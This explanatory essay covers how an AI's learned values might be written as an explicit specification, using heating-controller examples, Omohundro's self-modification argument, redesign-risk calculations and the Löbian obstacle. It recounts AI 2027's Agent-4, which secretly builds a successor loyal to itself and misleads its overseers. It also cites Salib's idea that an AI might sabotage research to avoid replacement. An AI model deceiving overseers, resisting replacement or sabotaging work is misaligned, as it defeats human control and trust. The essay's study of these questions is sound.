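# Converting a Neural-Network AI's Values into an Explicit Specification

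## What does it mean to write down a neural network's values?

A neural network is a program that turns numbers into other numbers, and its behaviour depends on adjustable quantities called weights. Today's large AI systems are neural networks with billions of weights. Anything such a system works towards comes from its weights, but neither its makers nor the system itself can simply read its goals from them. One proposal is that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would remove this difficulty by rebuilding itself on a readable or formally specified design, with its values written out. The forecasting scenario *AI 2027* contains a version of this idea.

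As a working definition, "values" means whatever in a system determines which outcomes it works towards across many situations, regardless of how the system stores them. A "specification" is an explicit statement, in mathematics, code or ordinary language, of what a system should pursue or avoid. A "successor" is any later system that the AI builds or becomes, including a modified version of itself.

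### Weights and training

Neural networks chain together many simple mathematical operations, as Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) explains for general readers. Programmers specify how these operations are arranged, but a training program sets the weights. It starts with more or less random weights, runs the network, scores the result, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the score. It repeats this a very large number of times. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019) notes that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while the knowledge it gains in training is stored in millions of weights. In ordinary software, by contrast, a feature exists because a person programmed it. Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* gives the example of a food delivery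 app that lets customers tip the driver.

A wall thermostat shows its target temperature on a dial, and anyone who wants a different target can turn it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues, 2026) describes replacing the thermostat in an occupied house in Madrid with a trained network. Every half hour, the network takes in readings such as room temperatures, the weather and the time of day, then sets the temperature of the water from the heat pump and the valves of the underfloor pipes. It learned to do this over 200 simulated winters in a computer model of the house. The household can still request 20 degrees, but how closely the network keeps to that target, which room it lets cool first and how much electricity it uses depend on all the weights together, and no single weight or line of code specifies any of them.

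The engineers wrote down a target in the formula that scored the network during training, but that formula is part of the training program, and the finished network runs without it. The network may also have learned something that merely accompanied a high score. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) describes an experiment in which a training program rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which needed a key. In training there were always more chests than keys, and the AI learned to collect every key. When the experimenters then placed it among twice as many keys as chests, it gathered all the keys before opening the last chest, even though half the keys were worthless. A specification copied from the reward formula would have misstated what this AI valued.

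### Three forms of specification

The most mathematical form is a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the system prefers. The scoring formula that Manjavacas and colleagues used comes close to one. With simpler symbols it reads:

score = −w · a · P / √(1 + C) − (1 − w) · b · C

P is the power the heat pump draws. C is the discomfort, measured as the number of degrees by which each room lies outside a comfort band, averaged over the rooms. The weight w sets how much energy matters relative to comfort (0.75 for the Madrid house), while a and b only bring the two terms to a similar size. The square root shrinks the energy penalty when rooms are uncomfortable, so the controller can use more energy to bring them back into the band. The score for a whole winter is the sum of the individual scores, with later ones discounted if necessary.

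A formula like this fixes trade-offs that the people who wrote it may never have considered. Because C is an average, one bedroom two degrees too cold in a five-room house counts the same as five rooms each 0.4 degrees too cold. In the simulated Madrid winter, the best controller let one bedroom fall as much as two degrees below the band. The averaging may have caused this, or the room may just be hard to heat; the temperature record alone isn't enough to tell which.

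The formula leaves the meaning of its symbols implicit. That meaning comes from a world model, the system's internal picture of its surroundings. The "temperature of the bedroom" could mean the warmth of the air or the number that arrives from the sensor. If it means the number, a controller could score well by warming the sensor. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, raises the same point about a chess robot with an internal counter of games won. If the robot's utility function refers to the counter, the robot can raise the counter without playing chess. A system's ontology is the set of things and states it uses to describe the world. A successor with a different ontology would need the old values restated in its own terms, a task called ontological translation.

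A readable program is a more familiar kind of specification. It might contain the line "if the living room is below 19 degrees and the time is after six, open its valve". Conventional heating controllers often run on if-else rules like this. A reader can see what the program does, but not why. The programmer may have chosen six o'clock because the family gets up then, or because electricity becomes cheaper. If the family starts working nights, a reader can't tell from the line alone whether it should change.

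Principles in ordinary language have the opposite problem. "Keep the family comfortable and don't waste energy" states a purpose but leaves nearly everything else to the reader. In *AI Goals Forecast*, Kokotajlo (2025) expects that even a thousand-page specification would be vague in some situations that matter. He points out that most legal codes are longer and have had more time to improve, yet judges still disagree in good faith about what they require. Similarly, an instruction to be honest does not settle whether white lies are allowed, or statements that are true but misleading. Something has to fill these gaps when the system acts, and if a trained network does so, part of the values is once again in the weights.

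### Explicit and transparent

Strictly speaking, a neural network's values are already written down. The weights are a list of numbers in a file, and together with the code that runs them they form an exact and complete description of what the network will compute from any input. This description is explicit, but it is transparent only if a reader can also tell from it what the system pursues, and a reader can't tell that from the Madrid controller's file.

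The chess program Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov, was transparent even though, like a neural network, it contained a great many numbers. Its engineers could have said what each number meant and predicted with some confidence what changing it would do, according to *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The same page attributes the difficulty of understanding networks to the level of description. A lecture on quantum fields wouldn't help someone who asks how a car's differential lets two wheels turn at different speeds, although the gears obey quantum physics. A table of weights describes a network at a similarly unhelpful level.

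A statement can also be easy to understand but far from exact, such as "Keep the family comfortable." The proposal needs a statement that is precise enough to build from and written in terms that show what the system is for.

### Two steps

Getting from a network to a rebuilt system takes two steps. The first is extraction, which means writing the network's values down as a specification. In the heating case, somebody would have to find out which tradeoffs the controller actually makes and write down something like "stay within a degree of the setting, except in the back bedroom when power use is high". The second is implementation, which means building a working system that follows the specification.

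Researchers can extract a network's values from its behaviour or from its internals. Mechanistic interpretability uses a network's weights and internal activity to work out what computation it performs. The two kinds of evidence may point to different values, and then someone has to decide which to record. Kokotajlo compares this case to a company with a lofty mission statement. The company discards the options that plainly conflict with the mission and picks the most profitable of the rest. It does consider the mission when making decisions, but a specification that recorded only the mission would predict the company's conduct badly.

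Implementation can fail even after a perfect extraction. If the builder of the new system trains another network with the specification as its score, that network may learn to collect keys even though the specification was about chests. The builder would then need to extract the new network's values too. Programming the new system directly avoids this particular problem but requires writing a capable system by hand.

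### Three standards of fidelity

Fidelity is how well a specification matches the original values, and people can mean quite different things by a good match.

Under the weakest standard, a specification only has to make the same choices as the network in the situations tested. Suppose engineers study a heating network, simpler than the one in Madrid, and write the rule "Send warm water when the rooms are colder than the setting." They build a controller that follows this rule and run it beside the network for ten simulated winters. The two agree on all of the roughly 58,000 decisions, one every half hour, so the specification meets the standard.

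But suppose the weights actually compute something closer to "send warm water when it is cold outside". In the simulated winters, cold weather and cold rooms always came together, so no test could distinguish the two rules. Then the family installs a wood stove. On a freezing evening, the stove heats the living room to 24 degrees. The engineers' controller shuts the water off, but the network keeps heating. The specification has met the first standard but failed the second, which requires the same choices in every situation.

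More testing is of limited help because there are too many situations to try. Five rooms with ten possible temperatures each, combined with ten outdoor temperatures, already make a million combinations, without counting sunshine, the time of day or a stove. Confidence about every situation presumably has to come from understanding the weights instead.

The second standard also requires the specification to reproduce accidental behavior. A network trained only on winter data will still produce a valve setting for a day in July, but that setting may reflect only an accident of the arithmetic, which few people would call a value. Kokotajlo thinks something similar may hold for much more capable systems, whose goals could be stable within a normal range of circumstances and unpredictable outside it.

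The third standard therefore requires that the original would endorse the specification on reflection, even if the two make different choices. The heating network cannot reflect, so it cannot illustrate this standard. An advanced AI might examine a draft specification, recognise some of its own habits as mistakes and accept a version without them. That version would fail the second standard by design. However, the AI would use its current values to judge what counts as a mistake, and those values are themselves in question. Reflection may also have more than one possible outcome. Kokotajlo observes that a philosophy student's verdict on a strange thought experiment can depend on its framing, or on a film the student saw the day before. If AI systems are like this, they could endorse any of several incompatible specifications.

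### The self-reading problem

There is little reason to think an AI is in a better position than its makers to know its values. The self-reading problem is the difficulty a neural-network AI has in finding out what it values from its own weights and behaviour. Running on a set of weights does not give an AI an understanding of them, just as having a brain does not make a person a neuroscientist. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from the same online supplement, makes this comparison for today's AIs. Asking the system does not solve the problem either. Language models will also report that they are hungry, the page notes, so their statements about what they would like to be are weak evidence of what goes on inside them. A much more capable AI might learn to read its weights, but being a neural network does not guarantee that it will.

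Copying raises no such problem. A technician can load the Madrid controller's file onto a second, identical machine and get the same heating decisions from the same readings, without knowing what the numbers mean. For the same reason, Salib grants that exact copies of an AI would have the same goals as the original. He adds a caveat about goals that refer to the AI that has them. If an AI aims to maximise the metal that it bends itself, its copy aims to maximise the metal that the copy bends, so the two compete.

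If the new system has a different design, the old weights won't fit into it, so the AI must specify what should carry over, which requires identifying it first. Salib concludes that, for learned goals in general, an AI could tie a more capable successor to them only after fully interpreting them. Distillation, which means training a new model to reproduce an old one's outputs, can change the design without this interpretation, but it may not preserve the old model's behavior in every situation because the new model learns from outputs on a finite set of inputs. If all of those inputs come from winters without a wood stove, the new model may match the old one on every input and still behave differently when a stove is lit.

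## Why would a superintelligence rebuild itself on a transparent design?

Writing down a network's values is a lot of work for a system that already acts on them. A superintelligence would presumably do it only if the written version had an advantage over the weights. In a March 2008 talk in Memphis, the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro described what that advantage might be.

### Omohundro's argument

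Omohundro starts from any system that picks the actions most likely to achieve its goal, whether it was built with a neural network, a theorem prover or something else. Once the system is powerful enough, it can also change its own software and hardware, and those changes last. It has a strong incentive to look for a faster algorithm, because that would help with everything it does afterward. But a change that slightly shifts its goals could ruin everything that follows, judged by the goals it has now. The system therefore has reason to study itself in detail before changing anything.

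At this point the system's goals may be only implicit in some algorithm. That might be enough if it planned to modify itself once, carefully, and then stop. But a system that can reason about the effects of its actions will realise that its later versions will modify themselves too. Those changes can serve its present goals only if the later versions know what those goals are, so it benefits from making them explicit now.

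One of Omohundro's examples is a chess robot that also plays checkers and has to weigh one game against the other. To add numbers, suppose every game takes an hour and the robot habitually plays four games of chess for each game of checkers. Then an upgrade cuts a chess game to half an hour. If the robot cared about the ratio of games, it should keep playing four to one, and checkers will now take up a third of its time. If it cared about the ratio of hours, it should play eight games of chess for each game of checkers. Before the upgrade both aims produced the same behaviour, so the robot never had to choose between them, and its successor now has to choose without guidance from the old habit.

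A utility function would settle the matter by specifying how much each kind of win is worth. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the paper behind the talk, Omohundro (2007) expects self-improving systems in general to clarify their goals and express them as utility functions. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) comes close to the full proposal. Omohundro argues there that systems will eventually want to redesign themselves completely, and that to do so they need a precise model of their current design, especially their utility function.

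All of this assumes that the system judges a change by its current goals. A chess robot that instead judged changes by how satisfied its future self would be might give itself a goal it was almost certain to achieve, such as standing still. It would have no reason to preserve its chess goals or write them down.

### From "as if" to a stored utility function

Omohundro also has an argument for why the goals should take the form of a utility function, and it comes from economics. A system with circular preferences wastes effort. If it prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, it will drive round and round without ever ending up better off by its own standards. Competitors have an incentive to find such weaknesses and profit from them. A system that inspects its own design can look for all of them, including those nobody has exploited yet, and remove the ones that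 are cheap enough to remove. According to the expected utility theorem, a system with no such weaknesses left behaves as if it had a utility function U and chose the action a with the highest expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · U(o)

Here P(o | a) is the probability the system assigns to outcome o if it takes action a, and the sum runs over all outcomes.

The theorem is about choices. Suppose a robot car contains only three rules: choose Memphis over New York, New York over Chicago, and Memphis over Chicago. An observer can predict its choices by giving Memphis, New York and Chicago utilities of 3, 2 and 1. Utilities of 30, 20 and 10 would work just as well, and the car stores none of these numbers. Similarly, training might make a neural network perfectly consistent without putting a utility function anywhere in its weights.

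Omohundro (2007), in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, claims that self-improvement leads systems to a particular architecture, which comes from John von Neumann's work on microeconomics. In the talk, he says it is critical for the system to represent its utility function explicitly. He bases this on the earlier point about future modifications, since consistency alone doesn't require an explicit representation. His example is an agent that loves books until a mutation, or a suggestion from an arsonist, gives it the goal of burning them. An agent with a clear record of its goals would presumably have a better chance of noticing the problem in time.

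The record doesn't obviously have to be a written utility function. In the 2013 version, Omohundro expects systems to store their data redundantly and with error detection, but they can store a file of weights that way too, and the backup would also protect against mutations. A backup stops helping when the successor has a different design, because comparing two files of numbers won't show whether two systems want the same things. The system needs a standard it can apply to both. A written utility function would be one, and the old network, kept running to judge proposed changes, might be another. So a self-modifying system has good reason to want a usable standard, but a somewhat weaker reason to want a written one.

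Omohundro lists cases in which a system would alter its utility function. If the function takes up a lot of storage, the system may delete parts it never expects to use. He considers this unlikely, but it might matter more for a faithful specification of everything a large network values, which could be very long. A system might also add a term that values retaliation, even when retaliating leaves the system worse off, and show it to a rival as a deterrent. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, likewise suggest that an AI might modify its utility function to cooperate or bargain better.

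Threats and promises of this kind work only if the other side can read them. Salib notes that AIs might reveal their plans by showing each other their code, as long as the other AI can understand it. Bargaining is therefore another reason for an AI to make its values readable. But this reason fits poorly with Omohundro's argument, because the bargaining AI wants readable values partly so that it can change them and convince others that it has.

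### The rebuild in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a forecast in the form of a story that describes how such a rebuild might happen. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues wrote it by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and they admit in the foreword that much of it is guesswork. The story is unusually concrete about what the AI would do and why, but it is not evidence that any of this will occur.

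The story concerns a fictional company, OpenBrain, and its AI research system, Agent-4. In autumn 2027, some staff begin to suspect that Agent-4 has goals of its own. In one of the two endings, an oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using it anyway. Agent-4's main task is to do the research for its successor, Agent-5, and it secretly intends Agent-5 to serve Agent-4 rather than the company. At first it knows as little as humans do about how AI goals work, but it has the equivalent of 300,000 superhuman researchers working at 60 times human speed.

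Agent-4 then runs into trouble with its own values, which are a sprawling collection of conflicting rules of thumb. It has to ask which of its preferences are its real goals and which are urges it doesn't endorse or mere means to an end. It postpones most of these questions and gives Agent-5 the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 is supposed to gather power and resources and remove threats, so that Agent-4 can go on growing and flourishing in whatever way it wants. Kokotajlo and colleagues point out in a footnote that Agent-4 does not itself have this goal. Its own goals are still a mess, and it has a lot of philosophy left to do to sort them out.

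Agent-4 rebuilds itself in November 2027, when it comes to understand its own cognition. It untangles its circuits, much as a programmer cleans up a badly written program, and the result is Agent-5, something between a neural network and a traditional program. Readable code replaces many of the weights, although it is very long and arcane. Agent-5 is smarter, faster, and cheaper to run than Agent-4. The rewiring continues until the middle of 2028.

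Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest that Agent-4 might get there in four stages:

1. It runs huge numbers of small experiments on tiny networks and builds theories of how they work. One thing to explain is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons.
2. It uses the theories to find understandable and more efficient algorithms for what small networks do, such as recognising images or predicting text as well as GPT-2, a language model from 2019.
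3. It finds out which of its techniques still work on larger networks and improves them until they scale.
4. It applies them to itself and identifies the important circuits in Agent-4.

AI 2027 uses "distilling" to mean Agent-4 turning a network into an algorithm, though the term usually means training a new model on an old one's outputs. Researchers have already reverse-engineered small networks that do addition, but the later stages are conjecture.

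In the story, the superintelligence rebuilds itself mostly to become more capable. Training makes small changes to the weights and keeps those that help, so it can get stuck with a mediocre design that no small change would improve much. Evolution left humans with a flawed eye for a similar reason. An engineer who understood the design could make a large change directly. Language models also tend to learn separate tricks for separate problems where a general method would work better. For example, they are far worse at arithmetic than a calculator, and a rebuilt system could include a calculator.

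This motive differs from Omohundro's and leads to a different result. Agent-4 rewrites much of its own thinking in readable form, but instead of writing down its values, it gives its successor an instruction that refers back to them. The new design also remains opaque to the people at OpenBrain. Agent-4 chooses this line of research partly because humans will find it hard to follow, and it answers their questions with needlessly confusing explanations.

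*AGI-Automated Interpretability is Suicide*, a forum post from 2023, separates abilities from values even more clearly. It describes an AI that works out the algorithms its own mind uses, writes them down and then improves them as ordinary code, without more expensive training. The post calls this a move from a black box to a white box. But it adds that the AI could convert only part of itself, and that if it had something like a "preferences box", this could remain a neural network. A superintelligence could therefore do most of the rebuilding in the proposal and still be unable to read its own values.

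The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is less specific about the route. It predicts that if AIs keep getting smarter, they will eventually be able to change themselves freely. They might learn to understand and edit their own weights, an AI produced by training might figure out how to build a much more comprehensible one, or it might happen in some other way. The supplement also predicts that an AI would use this ability to fix whatever it regards as flaws. An AI with something like curiosity, for example, might replace that drive with a more efficient calculation of what new information is worth. Such an AI would be rebuilding itself partly to change its values, so a specification that faithfully recorded the old ones would not serve its purpose.

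### Many redesigns in a row

An AI that wants to shape the distant future may have to redesign itself many times, and small risks add up. *Alignment Might Never Be Solved, By Humans or AI*, a 2022 forum post, makes this point about an AI that keeps changing its architecture and copying itself for as long as a billion years. The post argues that even if a reasonable effort keeps a successor's goals in line with its own 99% of the time, the AI may have to use enormous resources to do better.

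If each redesign independently preserves the goals with probability p, the goals survive n redesigns with probability pⁿ.

| Chance of success per redesign | All of 100 succeed | All of 1,000 succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% |

To have a 90% chance of keeping its goals through 1,000 redesigns, the AI needs a failure rate of no more than about one in 9,500 redesigns. The 37% is the chance that nothing has gone wrong by the hundredth redesign, not the share of the original values that the last system would hold. The calculation leaves out slow drift, in which each successor gets the goals slightly wrong.

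The calculation also treats failures as permanent, which seems fair, since a successor with the wrong goals would have no reason to restore the old ones. The constant 1% risk is harder to justify, because each successor is supposed to be more capable than the last and might also be better at checking the next one. If the risk halved with every redesign, the overall chance of success would never fall below about 98%.

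Moving to a transparent design could reduce the risk that an AI's goals change when it redesigns itself. Suppose, for illustration, that the conversion fails one time in ten, but that each later change to the readable system fails only one time in 10,000. After the conversion and 99 further redesigns, the goals have about an 89% chance of having survived, compared with 37% for an AI that kept its opaque networks and faced a 1% risk at each redesign. An AI that plans only five redesigns should keep the networks, which give it a 95% chance instead of 90%. With these numbers, converting is safer if the AI plans at least eleven redesigns, including the conversion. Omohundro's argument is therefore much stronger for an AI at the start of a long series of changes than for one that is nearly finished.

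### Would it take the risk?

Salib thinks most AIs able to improve themselves would decline to do so, because a more capable AI with different goals would threaten them for the same reasons it would threaten humans. In his example, training rewards an AI for making paper clips, but the AI comes to value bending metal into that shape. It then trains a more capable successor with the same reward, and the successor discovers that casting paper clips is more efficient and comes to value casting. The successor makes more paper clips than the original, but from the original's point of view it is wasting metal that could have been bent.

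Salib thinks that whether an AI refrains from improving itself depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognising that a more powerful AI might be dangerous, and giving a successor its own goals. He expects recognition to come first. Most people can follow the argument for the danger, only a few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has worked out how to give an AI exactly the goals they intend. If AIs find these things difficult in the same order, an AI of roughly human ability will understand the danger before it can remove it, and will stop improving itself until it can.

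This is mainly an argument about timing, because Salib agrees that an AI could safely improve itself once it knew how to pass on its goals. He ties the difficulty of passing them on to current methods, which scatter a learned goal across billions of weights, and he allows that it need not hold for every possible AI. Later changes would be easier to check on a readable design, which gives his cautious AI more reason to want one. But it would first have to rebuild itself, which is a bigger change than many of those it has been refusing.

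The AI also has to be able to wait. Salib observes that people are likely to stop running old models once they have better ones. If an AI expects people to replace it next year with something that doesn't share its goals, a successor with even a 50% chance of sharing them looks attractive. Salib answers that AIs might delay human research, for example by corrupting data or adding bugs to code. That could give an AI more time, but people would probably soon stop running an AI they caught doing it.

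Rival AIs could create the same pressure. In a story within *Alignment Might Never Be Solved, By Humans or AI*, an AI that wants to maximise paper clips has a two-day method for checking a successor. It then discovers 1,193 running copies of another AI, several of which are recklessly experimenting with improved successors. Many of these successors don't work or barely resemble the originals, but some seem successful. The first AI calculates that it must release its own successor within two hours or fall behind for good, so it settles for a shorter check. Competition like this makes self-improvement more likely and a slow, careful rebuild less likely.

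An AI may also find improvements that don't change its values, such as running the same weights on faster hardware or using a calculator. Salib accepts that better hardware is relatively low-risk, but he doubts that it is easy to get. The AI might have to build a semiconductor factory, which people could notice. He also thinks that an enormous increase in speed could by itself lead to new priorities, since a very fast mind would struggle to deal with a slow world.

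Faster hardware can also require a new network. The paper clip AI has rented a processor that can run a network much faster if certain connections are missing, but its own network doesn't have the right pattern of missing connections. To get the full benefit it needs a successor, so it again faces the problem of passing on its goals. Still, upgrades that leave the weights unchanged could probably improve an AI a great deal. They reduce the need for an early rebuild, and an AI that has already used them would be better equipped to attempt one.

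### What a transparent design costs

A superintelligence would also have less reason to rebuild itself if a readable system were less capable than a trained one. *AGI-Automated Interpretability is Suicide* relies on the assumption that algorithms taken from a network would run efficiently on ordinary hardware. The post calls this perhaps its shakiest assumption, because today's chips are already very good at the matrix multiplication that networks use.

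A commenter with about two decades of experience with neural networks doubted that most thinking could gain much from being rewritten as code. Arithmetic can, because people know exactly how it works and have nothing more to learn about it. In planning, a short program can search possible moves, but the search is only as good as its estimates of which moves are promising, and those estimates draw on a vast number of learned associations. The commenter thought that large networks already handle those associations about as efficiently as anything could. Networks can also keep learning, which a fixed algorithm can't easily do.

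The author replied that training can only find algorithms it can reach through small improvements. Evolution never produced steel bones, although they would be stronger, because no series of useful intermediate steps leads to them. An intelligent designer could go straight to the better algorithm. That is possible, but the author also conceded that no hand-written program comes close even to GPT-2. The record so far therefore supports the commenter's view, but it covers only human programmers, and a superintelligence might do better.

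A mixed design may be the most plausible outcome, with readable code for the parts that are easy to write out and networks for the rest. It would matter a great deal whether the values ended up in the code or the networks. "Keep the family comfortable" is easy to write, but recognising whether a family is comfortable may well require the kind of learned associations the commenter had in mind. If so, the values would be among the last parts to be converted to code.

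A similar argument took place in the comments on *Alignment Might Never Be Solved, By Humans or AI*. One commenter advised that if messy models are too hard to align, "don't build messy models," since neither people nor an AI must stick with a particular design, and it would be surprising if every design were too hard. The post's author answered that messiness comes in degrees, and that insisting on highly interpretable systems amounts to a tax on an AI's resources. That tax might never become negligible, and even a modest one could matter in a competition. If it slowed an AI's growth by a tenth, a rival that started with equal resources would double them ten times while the AI doubled its own nine times, leaving the AI with half as much as the rival.

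Another commenter expected the tax to be small or even negative. Sparse networks, in which most connections are missing, can run faster and are easier to verify. The author thought this possible but hardly inevitable.

*AI 2027* includes both the expectation that transparency may reduce capability and the expectation that it need not. Before the committee votes, worried staff propose going back to an earlier model, Agent-3, and having it design a transparent and trustworthy system, "even if less capable." The company's leaders are interested but don't want to lose their two-month lead over a Chinese competitor. Agent-4 later builds a partly readable system that is better than the old one in every way that matters to Agent-4. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute the difference to the designers' abilities, since Agent-3 doesn't understand the necessary techniques well enough to use them.

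Current practice looks closer to the position of the company's leaders. Companies that use AI to help develop their next systems still train neural networks. But people direct that work, and nobody can yet offer them a readable system of similar ability, so their choice is weak evidence about what a superintelligence would do if it could use either design.

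## What could the rebuilt system prove about itself?

Once the AI has extracted a formal specification of its values, it has to build a system that follows the specification. It may want stronger assurance than a good test record gives, and a formal proof could provide it. A formal proof is a list of statements in an exact symbolic language. Each statement is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, so a simple program can check the whole list.

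### A proof about a heating controller

For example, a controller might read the living room's temperature every half hour. If the reading is below 19 degrees, it runs the heating until the next reading. Otherwise it leaves the heating off. The specification requires every reading to be at least 18.5 degrees. Proving that the controller meets it also requires a world model, which here could be the assumption that the room loses at most half a degree in half an hour with the heating off and never cools with it on.

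If one reading is at least 18.5, the next one is too. When the room is at 19 or above, the heating stays off and the next reading is still at least 18.5. When it is between 18.5 and 19, the heating comes on and the room gets no colder. The same argument applies to each later reading, so the proof covers every winter the model allows, which no number of simulated winters could do.

If someone leaves a window open in January and the room cools by two degrees in half an hour, the proof is still valid, but its model no longer describes the house.

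The proof connects a program, a world model and a specification, and doesn't refer to the old network. If the network was really keeping the pipes from freezing, or letting the room drop to 16 degrees when electricity was expensive, the proof would be exactly the same. A specification that misstates the network's values can therefore still lead to a valid proof. The proof helps with implementing the specification, but not with extracting it from the network.

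A proof could relate the rebuilt system to the old network if the specification referred to that network. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) discusses using AI to translate software from one programming language to another, with a guarantee that the new program is equivalent to the old one. A rebuilt AI could have a similar specification, requiring it to give the same output as the old network for every input. Meeting that specification would satisfy the second standard of fidelity and reproduce the old network's accidents, without anybody learning what the network valued. Proving such equivalence is far beyond current tools. The software engineer Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, calls model weights "completely intractable to reason about", even for a small model with a few billion of them. Treating a computer's rounded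 numbers as exact real numbers would simplify the mathematics, but he thinks it would make the conclusions irrelevant.

### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem, from 1953, states that no program can correctly decide for every possible program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. This does not rule out all proofs about programs as complicated as an AI.

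Suppose a checker could always determine whether a controller will ever send out water above 60 degrees. For any program P, we could write a controller that first runs P and then, if P finishes, sends out water at 70 degrees. The checker's answer for this controller would reveal whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every P, so the checker can't exist.

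But the theorem is about a checker that must be right about every program. An AI that rebuilds itself needs a proof about only one program, which it can choose. The half-hourly controller has a short proof because its design is simple. A checker can also reject any program it can't verify. It will reject some safe programs, but the AI can submit another design. The theorem is therefore a reason for the AI to write programs that are easier to verify. It doesn't show that a capable program can be written this way, or that its proof would be short enough to find.

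### The Löbian obstacle

The heating controller follows a fixed rule, so one proof covers everything it will do. An AI's successor would make its own decisions, some based on reasoning the AI has never seen. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) describes the Vingean Principle, which requires a theory of trust between agents to allow for an agent that cannot predict what its successor will do. Such an agent must base its trust on general facts about how the successor decides.

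Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff tried to model this in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013). An agent "tiles" if it approves successors that resemble it, including in their goals, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. The simplest version runs into a problem called the Löbian obstacle.

Suppose agent A takes an action only if it can prove, in a formal system T, that the action is safe, where "safe" means whatever the specification demands. A wants to switch on a successor, B, which follows the same rule and uses the same system. A can reason as follows:

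1. B will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. So if B opens a valve, there is a proof in T that opening the valve is safe.
3. To conclude that opening the valve really is safe, A needs the principle "if T proves that this is safe, then it is safe".
4. A relies only on what T proves, so T has to prove this principle for every action B might take.
5. By Löb's theorem, T can prove "if T proves S, then S" only when T already proves S itself.

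A can therefore guarantee that an action of B's is safe only if A could have proved it safe on its own. A would have to check B's possible actions one by one, but B was built to think of things A can't.

Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that a consistent system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. Suppose such a system, T, proves "if T proves S, then S" for some statement S. Add to T the assumption that S is false, and call the enlarged system T*. T* then proves that T does not prove S. But if T doesn't prove S, then T* is consistent, because a contradiction derived from "S is false" would amount to a proof of S. So T* proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, T* must then be inconsistent, which means that T proves S.

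There may be nothing wrong with B or T. A uses T for every decision, but it can't prove within T that T is reliable.

One way around this is to give each successor a slightly weaker system. Let T₁ be T plus the axiom that whatever T proves is true, let T₂ be T₁ plus the axiom that whatever T₁ proves is true, and so on. An agent using T₁₀₀ can approve a successor using T₉₉, which can approve one using T₉₈. After 100 handovers, the sequence reaches T and ends. The AI could start with a million levels instead, and the systems would hardly differ on practical matters such as heating. However, Demski and colleagues treat an agent at two moments as two parties, one of which has to trust the other. If each later decision uses up a level, a million levels may not last long. This approach also prevents any successor from adopting stronger axioms than its maker had.

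Another approach replaces proof with probability. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. An agent can be 99.99% confident that T's theorems are true without proving that they are. Armstrong didn't show that such an agent would leave its own design unchanged. Demski and colleagues offer some first results, which they describe as mathematical sketches.

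Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which means they choose the action they would have wanted to commit to in advance. If such an agent picks its entire policy in a single calculation, and its payoff depends only on its outward behaviour, it never strictly prefers to modify itself, because it could get the same payoff by behaving as the modified agent would. But no powerful agent could work out all its decisions at once.

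An agent that decides one case at a time can do worse than if it chose all its actions together. Suppose it chooses twice between a green and a red button, with its memory of the first choice erased. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it thinks it will press green on the other occasion with probability p, the expected payoff is 10p dollars for green and 5(1 − p) dollars for red. It therefore presses red whenever p is below one third, even though pressing green twice pays the most. This gives it a reason to modify itself. Demski and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the agent's separate choices are coordinated. They are not satisfied with this, because the agent then trusts itself on the basis of "a bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its decisions are good.

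Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. A reasoner that uses it comes to trust its own later estimates. If the reasoner learned that it would eventually give a statement a probability of at least 90%, it would give that statement roughly 90% or more now. This holds only in the long run, though, and the known algorithm is far too slow for practical use.

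A practical agent may not need any of this, because the obstacle only stops an agent that acts solely on proofs. Mathematicians rely on each other's theorems without first proving that mathematics is consistent, and an AI could likewise accept T because nobody has found a contradiction in it after long use. The risk that T is unsound also wouldn't grow with each redesign, unlike the independent risks in the earlier calculation, because every successor would depend on the same assumption. The larger risks are probably elsewhere, for example in the world model.

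A could also stay in charge of checking B's proofs. The obstacle concerns proofs that A hasn't seen. If B presents its proof that opening the valve is safe, A can go through it line by line and reach the conclusion itself. B can then find ideas that A would never have had, as long as A checks them before B acts.

### Two proposals for provably safe AI

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes something like this for society as a whole. An AI may write code and its proof, but not the program that checks the proof. Hardware would run only code that came with a valid proof. The idea builds on "proof-carrying code", which George Necula proposed in a 1998 thesis, and relies on proofs being harder to find than to check. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length, but one checker for the Metamath system is only 300 lines of Python.

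Tegmark and Omohundro divide the work into discovering the algorithm, writing the specification, writing the code, and proving that the code meets the specification. They want humans to keep control of the specification, with help from AI. A superintelligence rebuilding itself would write the specification too.

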